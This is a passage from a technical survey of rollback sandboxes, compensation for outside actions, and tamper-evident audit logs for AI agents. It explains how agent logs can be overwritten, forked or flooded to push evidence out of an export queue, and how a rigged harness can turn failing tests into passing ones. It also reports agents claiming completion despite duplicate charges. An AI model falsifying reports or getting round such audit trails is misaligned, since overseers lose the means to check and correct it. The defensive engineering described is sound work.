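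People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a file they restored in a minute, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. But the reports show that protecting only the project folder, as Git and DeltaBox do, doesn't cover a common kind of accident.

YoloFS covers the whole disk. It is part of the operating system's core, and an agent's commands can reach files only through it. It stores every change in a holding area and leaves the real files unchanged until the user commits the changes. The agent can't commit them because YoloFS rejects commit requests from any program on the agent's side.

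YoloFS solves two problems with overlays. Renaming a file in an overlay usually means copying it, which is slow for large files. YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from a table of their names and locations, so it can rename a file by changing the table. It also takes snapshots without adding layers, by writing each change to an append-only journal and marking each snapshot there. Even hundreds of old snapshots therefore don't slow down the agent's work.

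Here is how the journal might look, in simplified form, if the bookkeeper's agent had used YoloFS and noticed the missing invoice. The client's name is Acme.

| Agent's step | Journal entry | Snapshot marker |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the March file | Rename `march.pdf` to `acme-march.pdf` | "March done" |
| Rename the April file | Rename `april.pdf` to `acme-april.pdf` | "April done" |
| Run the clean-up script | Delete `may.pdf` | "Clean-up done" |
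| Go back | Travel to "April done" | |
| Rename the May file | Rename `may.pdf` to `acme-may.pdf` | "May done" |

After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed. The script printed nothing, but YoloFS would have listed `may.pdf` as deleted, and the agent could have gone back. To rebuild the earlier state, YoloFS replays the journal up to "April done" and leaves out the deletion. The deletion stays in the journal, so the bookkeeper can still find out what the script did. Rolling back with ZFS, by contrast, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

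At the end, the bookkeeper sees a list of the net changes, which would be three renamed files. The review also lists any files the agent tried to open without permission and any access rules that changed during the session. The bookkeeper can commit the changes, abort the session or decide later. However, YoloFS doesn't hold back email. If the agent emailed the client before the bookkeeper committed the changes, the client could open the shared folder and find the old file names.

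Nobody can undo the disclosure of a password, so YoloFS checks access to sensitive files before it happens. A rule on a file or folder can allow access, forbid it, allow only reading, or require the user's permission, either for all access or only for changes. Suppose a routine build command runs a hidden script that tries to read the user's private login key. YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user which program is trying to read which file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

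Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, would use all this to catch its own mistakes. They wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In three tasks, the agent could have predicted the damage by reading one script. In five, it would have had to follow a chain of files, and in the other three, the command was a compiled program that it couldn't easily read.

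Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them. In one of those, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

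All of these changes were still waiting for approval, so the researchers count the three as cases that a user could correct. They didn't test whether users would, because a program answered the agent's requests. A person in a hurry might also decide that the deployment looked normal. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes two deleted files easy to spot. In a separate speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files with a delay of 3.5 seconds, and nobody would read a list that long.

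Another test measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user during 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, without YoloFS, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that its permission requests are more informative. Codex requested permission in all 11 destructive tasks, but each request showed only a harmless-looking command.

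### Recovery by a person and search by an agent

A company rarely has to restore a database after an accident, but it may not notice the problem for days, so it needs old snapshots stored where an agent can't delete them. An agent searching for a solution restores snapshots much more often. In the searches that Dong and colleagues recorded, it saved its state about 26 times and went back about 28 times, usually to a recent point. It needs to do this without waiting for a person, and it has no use for the snapshots once the search is over. DeltaBox deletes snapshots when the search can no longer return to them, which keeps memory use down but means they can't serve as backups.

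An agent can do much better if it can return to an earlier snapshot. Guo and colleagues let an agent do this whenever it lost in a version of the game Mario, and within 100 steps it scored 15 times as high as an agent that had to start again. The ratio was 1.4 in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain comes from taking snapshots rather than restoring them, because taking one changes the timing of the game. An agent that took snapshots but couldn't restore them scored higher than one without snapshots, though lower than one that could restore them.

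If only the environment is restored, the agent's context still describes files and programs that no longer exist. Planarian therefore adds a note to the context that describes the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point. It keeps the existing context because cutting it back would remove the record of what had failed, and the agent might try it again. Replit's checkpoints instead return the agent's memory to the earlier moment, which suits a user who wants to abandon a whole line of work.

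Search makes a transcript harder to audit, because the transcript of an agent that tried five fixes contains the commands for all five, but the final files reflect only one. A reviewer who reads "deleted the old settings" has to find out whether the agent later restored a snapshot from before the deletion. The harness can make this much easier by recording every restore and the snapshot it returned to, as YoloFS does in its journal.

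Letting an agent return to an earlier state is also safer than letting it make changes final. YoloFS separates these two powers. The agent can move freely between snapshots in the holding area, and it can reverse a mistaken move by going forward again. An agent that could roll back the live disk might discard a colleague's work or erase the only record of its own mistake.

### Events between two snapshots

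Comparing two snapshots shows only the net difference between them, so a file that an agent created, uploaded and deleted in between does not show up. More frequent snapshots help only with events whose effects are still present when a snapshot is taken. In the module-shadowing experiment, a snapshot after every command would have caught any marker file that an agent deleted with a later command, but not one that was created and deleted during a single command.

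Some ways of reducing the overhead of snapshots also remove evidence. DeltaBox has an optional setting that skips the full snapshot after a command that only reads files, which applied to 77% of the steps in one recorded search. These commands leave the disk unchanged, so the agent has nothing new to restore, but an investigator who suspects a leak would be most interested in what the agent read. DeltaBox can also take a snapshot before it runs a project's tests and restore it afterwards, so that leftover test files don't affect the next attempt. The restore would also remove the traces of anything harmful a test did.

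A snapshot doesn't record who made a change. If an agent and a colleague both edit a shared folder between 10:00 and 10:05, comparing the snapshots from those two times shows the combined edits but not who made which. An overlay is better evidence of who made a change, because only programs in the agent's session write to its change layer. YoloFS also groups the changes under the command that was running at the time. This grouping can mislead if the agent starts a program in the background and then runs another command, because changes the background program makes during the later command will appear under that command.

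The YoloFS journal is the most detailed record that any of these systems keeps, but it was designed for undoing changes. It lists which file changed and how, but not which program changed it. Once a file is in the holding area, further edits before the next snapshot add nothing to the journal. The journal records every attempt to open a file that YoloFS refused or asked the user about, but it has no entry when the agent opens a file that the rules already allowed it to read. If a user had given the agent general access to a folder of contracts, the journal could not show which contracts the agent had opened.

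## Transactions that reach outside services

If an agent books a flight and the operator then restores the sandbox to a snapshot from before the booking, the airline still has the reservation. The rollback may also erase the reference number needed to cancel it, and an agent that resumes from the snapshot may book again. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials in which an agent's task had to be abandoned, so its email should not have gone out. A system that restored a checkpoint and replayed the agent's steps sent the email in 200 of the trials.

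### Four classes of outside action

An operator's options for handling an outside action depend on whether it has already left the agent's system and on what the receiving service allows.

| Class | Example | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back until approved | An email waiting in a queue | Discard it | Nothing outside |
| Reversible by the service | A cloud file moved to the trash | Ask the service to restore it | Anything others did while it was missing |
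| Compensated only | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Cancel it | The fee |
| Recorded only | An email that someone has read | Keep the evidence and send a correction | The whole effect |

An email is in the first class until it is sent and in the last class afterwards, so the system has to classify it before the agent sends it. Atomix does this with an adapter, a short piece of code around each tool that labels the tool's type of effect. With the correct label, Atomix held back all 500 unwanted emails and delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

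Holding back every action would be safest, but an agent often needs the result of one action before it can take the next. Atomix can hold back an email because the agent can continue once it receives confirmation that the email is queued. A reservation has to return a real booking reference, so Atomix makes the reservation immediately and cancels it if the task fails.

Services often let an action be undone only before a deadline. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that services send the conditions for undoing an action along with its result. If a task used one service that allowed 24 hours and another that allowed two, software could work out that the whole task could be undone only within two hours. The conditions could also show that a service would undo the action but keep the payment.

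### Sagas and GoEX

The idea of compensating for completed steps comes from databases. A long transaction can lock records for hours and make everyone else wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and writing a compensating transaction, *C*, for each one that might need undoing. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees that either every step completes or the sequence is

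*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *T*ⱼ is the last step that succeeded. It compensates for the latest step first.

Their example is an airline reservation. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, a saga adds one, and another customer then adds another, making 42. To cancel the saga's booking, the system must subtract one and leave 41, because restoring the original 40 would lose the other customer's booking. Compensation therefore doesn't return the database to its earlier state. The drawback of sagas is that other people can see and use their intermediate results, which an ordinary transaction would hide.

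In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied compensation to actions that language models choose. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so a system should let the model act and let the user undo the action. GoEX keeps a table that pairs each call with the call that reverses it. If a call has no entry, GoEX prompts the model for a reverse call, tries it when needed, and records whether it worked. The aim is for the model to be wrong about how to reverse each call at most once.

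One wrong reversal may be tolerable for a Slack message but not for a large payment. *SagaLLM*, a later system, also uses a model to find the compensating call and its inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM because the model may invent the call or its inputs. GoEX lets developers avoid this risk by filling in the table themselves and restricting the agent to calls they know how to reverse.

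For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and supplies only that service's login details, so an agent sending a Slack message can't reach the user's bank. This wouldn't prevent the accident described at the start of Patil and colleagues' paper, where an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, because the user asked for an email to be sent and the assistant would therefore have email access.

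### One task through Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools, keeps file changes provisional and holds back outside actions until it has checked them together. In the main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, runs commands to summarize the failures, writes a note about the repair, and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call.

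**Prepare.** Cordon opens a transaction for the task and attaches every tool call to it. Each tool must declare what it reads, what it changes and whether it needs approval. Cordon rejects a call whose effects can't be described, or records it as a violation.

**Execute.** The agent's commands run in a temporary copy of the project, with no network access by default. Afterwards, Cordon saves the changed files as shadow files, along with a list of the real files they would replace or delete. So far, only the agent can read its new repair note. The Slack message goes into an outbox as an entry containing the destination, a pointer to the text, a link to the results the text came from, and its approval and delivery status.

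Cordon follows those links from the message to the summary and then to the logs. Because the logs contain a key, Cordon can treat the message as sensitive even if the key doesn't appear in it. A filter that searched outgoing text for the key would miss a paraphrased or encoded version. Depending on its rules, Cordon blocks the message or asks a person to approve it. Approval covers only that message, to that channel, for a limited time.

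To commit, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to make final. It then copies the shadow files into the real project and releases the message.

**Acknowledge.** Once the message has gone, Cordon changes its status in the outbox from pending to released.

**Recover.** If Cordon crashes, what it does next depends on how far the task had got.

| State before the crash | Action after restarting |
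|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that a command ran | Cancel the task |
| Some commands had run | Ask a person to review it, since Cordon can't tell how far they got |
| Checks were under way | Return to the checks |
| The commit list was complete | Finish if the files still match the list; otherwise roll back |
| The message had gone | Don't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

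A crash after the message is sent but before Cordon updates the outbox could still cause a duplicate. Cordon therefore gives each message an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. The key helps only if the service checks it.

### What Cordon caught and what it leaves out

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 tasks, each designed to include a harmful action. In one, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed the settings for remote logins. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45 tasks, while Cordon stopped it every time. The researchers also imitated nine existing kinds of defense and tried each on five tasks. In total, these defenses stopped the harm in 14 tasks, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26.

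The comparison favors Cordon because the researchers built the tasks around harms that can be seen only by connecting several steps, which is what Cordon does. Only two of the five kinds of harm, covering 18 of the 45 tasks, involved sending information out. The perfect score is therefore better evidence about protecting files than about controlling outside services.

The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request. It took 23.6 seconds when the reviewer refused every request, because many tasks ended early. Cordon did not reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a customer-service test, and 100% either way on a set of command-line tasks. The researchers don't report how often Cordon asked for approval during these harmless tasks. That number matters because even a safe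 summary of a log that contains a key could trigger a request.

In rollback tests on five failed tasks, run three times each, Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. A Git reset followed by a clean-up worked in 12 trials but failed on the task that had changed file permissions, most of which Git doesn't track. These trials compared files, though, and Cordon can't undo a message that has left the outbox. It can only record where the message went and what it was based on, so that someone can compensate for it.

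Cordon's guarantees don't cover plugins it doesn't support or tools whose effects it can't observe. Commands that need the network also seem to be a gap. Cordon lets them contact permitted addresses and logs the traffic, so requests apparently go out while the command is running instead of waiting in the outbox.

The outbox is fairly independent of the agent, since a separate service writes it and the agent's commands can change only their temporary copy of the project. But it records what Cordon sent, not what the recipient did with it, so an auditor still needs the payment company's records to find out whether a payment went through.

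### A flight, a payment and an email

Suppose a travel company's agent has to book a seat, charge the customer's card and email a confirmation. The seat costs the company $400, and the customer pays $450. The airline charges $30 for a cancellation, and the card processor keeps a $12 fee if the company refunds the payment. The system holds the email until the other two steps succeed. The agent books the seat, but the charge fails.

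| What happened to the payment | What the system does next | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declined the card | Cancels the seat and discards the email | $30 |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | Confirms the charge and sends the email | None |
| It went through, the reply got lost, and the customer has since withdrawn | Refunds the card, cancels the seat and discards the email | $42 |

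In the first case, there is no charge to refund. The company could have avoided the $30 by having the bank reserve the money before the agent booked the seat and collecting it afterwards. A declined card would then have stopped the task before there was anything to cancel.

In the second case, the task can simply continue. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery.

The third case shows why the order of compensation matters. If the system cancels the seat first and the refund then fails, the customer has paid $450 for nothing. If it refunds the card first and the cancellation fails, the company has an unwanted seat, which it can try to cancel again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar rule that limits undoing a step while a later step still depends on it.

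### When the reply gets lost

The agent can't tell from a timeout whether the customer has paid. Giving up may leave the customer with a charge and no ticket, and trying again may charge them twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that produced faults like this. When the first request had gone through and the agent could look it up, the strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of trials. When the first request was still on its way, they looked, found nothing and tried again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of trials.

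An idempotency key can solve this. The agent sends the same key with both attempts, and the payment company carries out only one of them. More careful checking could work only if the agent knew how long a request can take to arrive. When Li made every service accept idempotency keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The agents' reports were little help in finding the duplicates that did occur, because in 90% of those trials the agent reported that it had completed the task.

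*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also found that the services mattered more than the agents' skill. It ran 12 tasks on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with and without a lost reply, and counted only trials in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong. The agents attached keys to their requests. When only three of the tasks used services that recognized the keys, the agents recovered from the lost reply in 33% of trials. When all 12 tasks used such services, they recovered in 97%.

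Keys did not help when a fault interrupted an action with several parts. On four tasks of this kind, agents that retried with keys never recovered. Agents that first checked the state of the service recovered in 26% of trials, but every recovery was on the same task. On the other three tasks, they either couldn't see what was half-finished or had no permitted way to repair it.

### When compensation fails or comes too late

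A compensating action is another request to an outside service, so it can fail or time out like the original request. If a bug in the cancellation code caused the failure, running the code again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the code that works differently, or asking a programmer to repair the first. They admit that relying on a person is inelegant but call it practical, since the unfinished saga doesn't lock any records while it waits. In the travel example, an employee could phone the airline, but would need the booking reference, the fare and a list of the attempts so far. The company should keep these where a rollback of the agent's sandbox can't erase them.

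The agent may also lack permission to compensate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate permission. The first approach is faster, but an agent that can issue refunds freely can give away money. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent refund no more than the original charge, and only to the same card. Permission can also expire before anyone discovers the error. None of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classified tested whether an agent could reverse an outside action after its permission had expired.

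Some tasks end with two actions that nobody can reverse, such as emails to a customer and a hotel. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, the task is left half finished. Atomix then stops and reports which email went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent half-finished tasks like this, because the two mail servers would have to coordinate to deliver both messages or neither.

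Compensation may also come after someone has relied on the original action. If the agent had sent the confirmation email before charging the card, the customer might have booked a $200 non-refundable hotel room before the bank declined the payment. The company could cancel the seat and apologize, but the customer would still have paid for the room. The agent can avoid this by holding the email until the payment clears.

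## Append-only logs that show tampering

The travel company can refund the right card only if its records of the booking and the charge are still accurate. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Stricter file permissions would stop most such programs, but not an administrator or an attacker with the administrator's password. A tamper-evident log can't stop them either, but anyone who kept one short code from before the change can detect the tampering.

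### From a chain to a tree

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, much as each Git commit contains its parent's identifier. Suppose the travel company's log has eight entries, and entry 6 records a $450 refund. If someone changes the amount to $45, they have to rewrite entries 7 and 8 to match. This changes the hash of entry 8, called the head of the chain, so anyone who kept the old head can detect the change.

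Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records like this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to stop people from backdating documents. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash in The New York Times every week. If someone changed the old records, they would no longer match the hash in the copies of the newspaper held by libraries.

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that an entry belongs to a chain with a known head, an auditor has to recompute every later hash. That means two more hashes for entry 6 here, but almost a million for an early entry in a log of a million entries.

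A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆, *h*₇, *h*₈ |
| Pairs | *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ |
| Groups of four | *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈ |
| Root | *R* |

Suppose the auditor has the root and a copy of entry 6. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company sends three hashes: *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₋₄. The auditor then does the following:

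1. Hash entry 6 to get *h*₆.
2. Hash *h*₅ and *h*₆ together to get *h*₅₆.
3. Hash *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈ together to get *h*₅₋₈.
4. Hash *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈ together and compare the result with *R*.

If they match, the log contains entry 6 exactly as the auditor has it. The auditor hasn't seen any other entry, which is useful if the others concern other customers. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

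A second kind of proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₆. The company now sends *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the company had altered entry 3 in the meantime, *h*₁₋₄ would differ, and no three hashes it could find would produce both roots.

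Crosby and Wallach developed efficient versions of both proofs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). *Right to History* (2026) proposes a log of this kind for agents and notes that Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in 2013. A browser uses a website's certificate to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false certificate for Google. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where the owner of a web address can look for any they didn't request.

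Major browsers reject a certificate that lacks a log operator's signed promise to include it, so an attacker gains little by keeping a false certificate out of the logs. Agents' actions usually face no such check. A payment company, for example, will charge a card whether or not anyone has logged the request.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to agents' tool calls. The recorder saves eight fields for each event, which might look like this for the travel company's refund.

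| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs the model proposed | Refund $450 to the customer's card |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their version and the verdict | Refund limit, version 12: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and when | A supervisor, at 10:14 |
| Execution | The exact request the software sent | The call to the payment company |
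| Effects | The response, error or change in state | The refund's reference number |
| Context provenance | The sources used and the environment | The customer's message; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The refund tool's hash |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked, and with what authority | The booking agent, for refunds up to $500 |

Recording intent and execution separately lets an investigator see whether the software did what the model proposed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

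The recorder encrypts the full contents of each event and stores them separately. The log itself holds a hash of the contents, the hash of the previous entry, and a few unencrypted details such as the tool's name and the time. After a fixed number of events, called an epoch, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over them. It then combines the tree's root, *M*ₜ, with the result from the previous epoch:

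*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).

Finally, it publishes the 32-byte hash *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. This is called anchoring. If someone later deletes a whole epoch, the next anchored hash will have no matching predecessor.

Anchoring more often costs more, but it shortens the time an attacker has to rewrite recent events. The researchers measured how much computation each anchor needed and estimated the fees on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. They assumed one event a second.

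| Events per epoch | Longest time before anchoring | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Anchoring directly on Ethereum would cost about $6,900 instead of $2.30, so the choice of network affects the cost far more than the size of the epoch does.

The median time to record an event was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The paper's abstract presents 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as additions, but they are totals, so the overhead is about half as large. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder had to prepare an anchor. Even that is short compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose its next step.

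### What the recorder detected

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. In the fork test, they created a second version of the log that was valid on its own.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
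| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later entry held its hash. The tree detected these changes, but only because the tampering did not alter the finished tree. An attacker who controls the machine could recompute both the chain and the tree, which would amount to a fork that only the anchor exposes.

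These scores mainly confirm that the software applies the mathematics correctly. They are weak evidence of how often the recorder would catch a real attacker, who would probably try to keep an event from being logged at all.

The recorder's searchable fields also made incidents easier to investigate. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just the relevant one. Any log with well-designed fields could be searched this way, without hashes or a blockchain.

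### Microsoft's draft specification

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* describes a similar log for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks and records what agents do. This log also uses a hash chain and a Merkle tree, but the version in the current draft gives weaker protection in several ways.

An entry's hash covers nine fields, including the action, the resource it affected, and the outcome. It doesn't cover the fields for who approved the action, which version of the policy applied, or the hash of the action's inputs. The specification warns that someone could change these fields without invalidating the entry. Microsoft plans to cover them in the next version. Until then, a developer could put the approver's name in the general data field, which the hash covers.

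The toolkit doesn't yet anchor its log outside the operator's systems. The function meant to do so only labels the record "local". An operator could therefore replace the whole log with a valid new one without detection, unless someone else had kept an old root.

Microsoft also requires that logging never delay the agent. Events wait for export to other systems in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software drops the oldest event and adds one to a count of dropped events, which doesn't show what they contained. The specification lists the queue limit as a defense against an attacker who floods the log. The limit does protect the computer's memory, but an attacker could follow a harmful action with a thousand trivial ones to push the evidence out of the queue before the software exports it.

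### Entries that were false from the start

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since someone fixed the root, but not that the entry was correct to begin with. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a rigged harness changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the transcript. A tamper-evident transcript would have preserved the false results and supplied valid proofs for them.

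An entry can also be accurate but easy to misread. In another part of Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's signed log contains a confirmation from the chat window under an employee's account. Company policy requires approval through a separate authorization server, which has no record of any. The log entry is genuine, but it shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation.

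Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field contain the approver's own cryptographic signature for that specific action, so that the agent can't write the approval itself. The signature proves that someone used the approver's key, but not that they read what they approved.

If an attacker takes over the machine that runs the recorder, every entry from then on may be false. Entries already anchored are still protected. In the example above with 100-event epochs, the attacker could rewrite at most the previous 100 seconds of entries.

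### Entries that nobody wrote

Hashes can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded event never gets a number.

An audit log can lose records without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss when several programs wrote to one log at the same time. With two programs, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by sending every event through a single writer, which puts simultaneous events in order.

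An operator can stop an agent from skipping the log by recording its actions at a gateway, a program that the agent's outgoing requests pass through. The agent then has no control over what the gateway records. But the gateway misses anything that takes another route, and it records requests, not their effects. For instance, it could have logged the command that started the bookkeeper's clean-up script, but not the script's deletion of the May invoice. An outsider also has to trust the operator not to switch the gateway off. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day certify that the gateway is running a published version of its code.

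*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that must write an entry to an append-only store before it allows an action, so a crash or a full queue can't produce an action without a record. The trail covers only actions that pass through the system, although the paper calls it complete. An entry written before the action can't include the outcome, so the system needs a second entry for that.

Writing first also means the agent has to stop whenever the log is unavailable. Microsoft made the opposite choice, and each choice suits different work. A travel company can probably delay a refund for a minute to be sure of a record, but it would be harder to justify stopping an agent that keeps a hospital's computers running.

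In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request, rather than the agent's operator, sign a record of it. In his protocol, Sello, the agent presents a token, a signed digital permit that also contains its owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token, handles the request, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key so that only the owner can read it, then signs it and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the token's hash. Neither the agent nor its operator has the keys needed to forge a receipt.

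Such a receipt is better evidence of a payment than anything the agent's operator could write. The main weakness is adoption, since services currently have no reason to issue receipts, as Figuera concedes. A dishonest service could also agree with the operator to omit a receipt. And an agent that deletes local files without contacting any service would generate no receipts.

### Different versions for different readers

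An operator could keep two versions of a log, one with the $450 refund for the customer and one without it for the tax authority. Each would receive valid proofs for their own version, and they would discover the difference only if they compared roots.

Outside witnesses can compare roots for readers. A witness is an independent organization that keeps a record of the last root it signed. Before signing a new root, it requires proof that the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

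Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to break the rules and sign both. If readers required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. But then the log would stall whenever two witnesses were offline, whereas with three signatures it could continue.

Anchoring a log's hashes on a blockchain serves a similar purpose. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the first hash published for an epoch counts, and a second one from the same recorder is evidence of misconduct, though someone has to check for it. An operator can also delay an anchor, which leaves recent events open to rewriting for longer, and outsiders will notice only if they monitor the schedule.

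Neither witnessing nor anchoring checks whether the log's entries are true. Honest witnesses could all sign a log full of false entries, because their signatures show only that everyone is seeing the same log and that nobody has rewritten it since they last signed. Anchoring also doesn't back up the log. If the operator loses the contents and nobody has a copy, the hash on the blockchain proves that a record existed but can't be used to recover it.

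### When the law requires deletion

An agent's log can contain names, medical details and private messages. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits how long companies may keep personal data and often gives people a right to have it erased. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and nobody can delete anything from a public blockchain.

The usual solution is to keep only hashes in the log and store the contents elsewhere, where the company can delete them. Microsoft's specification requires this when old entries expire. Once the contents are deleted, the chain still passes its checks, but an auditor can no longer read what the agent did.

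Encryption offers another way to erase contents, since destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so an operator can also show an auditor selected events without revealing the rest. But it derives these keys from a key for the whole epoch, so anyone with the epoch's key can recompute an event's key after it has been destroyed. To erase an event, the operator therefore has to destroy the epoch's key too, after re-encrypting any events it wants to keep. The paper's formula derives the epoch's key from a master secret, so the operator would have to replace or destroy that as well. Generating an unrelated random key for each event may be simpler, but it requires storing many more keys.

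Even then, the unencrypted details could show that an agent used a hospital's records tool at 3 a.m. A hash can also reveal short, predictable contents. Someone who suspects that an entry contains only a certain person's email address can hash that address and compare the two hashes. Adding a long random value to the contents before hashing them prevents this, provided the company deletes that value along with the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the country, the remaining details and how long the company keeps them.

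A company could also hide an agent's mistake by erasing the contents of a log entry and citing a privacy request. Logging each deletion as a new entry, with the reason and the name of whoever authorized it, would help because an auditor could then at least ask to see the request.

### What the rules ask of deployers

The auditability principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work of logging between developers and deployers. Developers should build logging that captures an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should configure the logs for their own use, protect them, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

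This voluntary guidance recommends tamper evidence, but not a log independent of the company that built or runs the agent. It also conflicts with the Agent Flight Recorder on whether to log reasoning. Reasoning can help an investigator understand a decision, but it is the model's own account, so it belongs in a log as the agent's statement, not as a record of what happened.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its logging rules cover only high-risk systems. These would usually include an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that writes code for a travel website. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the current wording of the three main articles.

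| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
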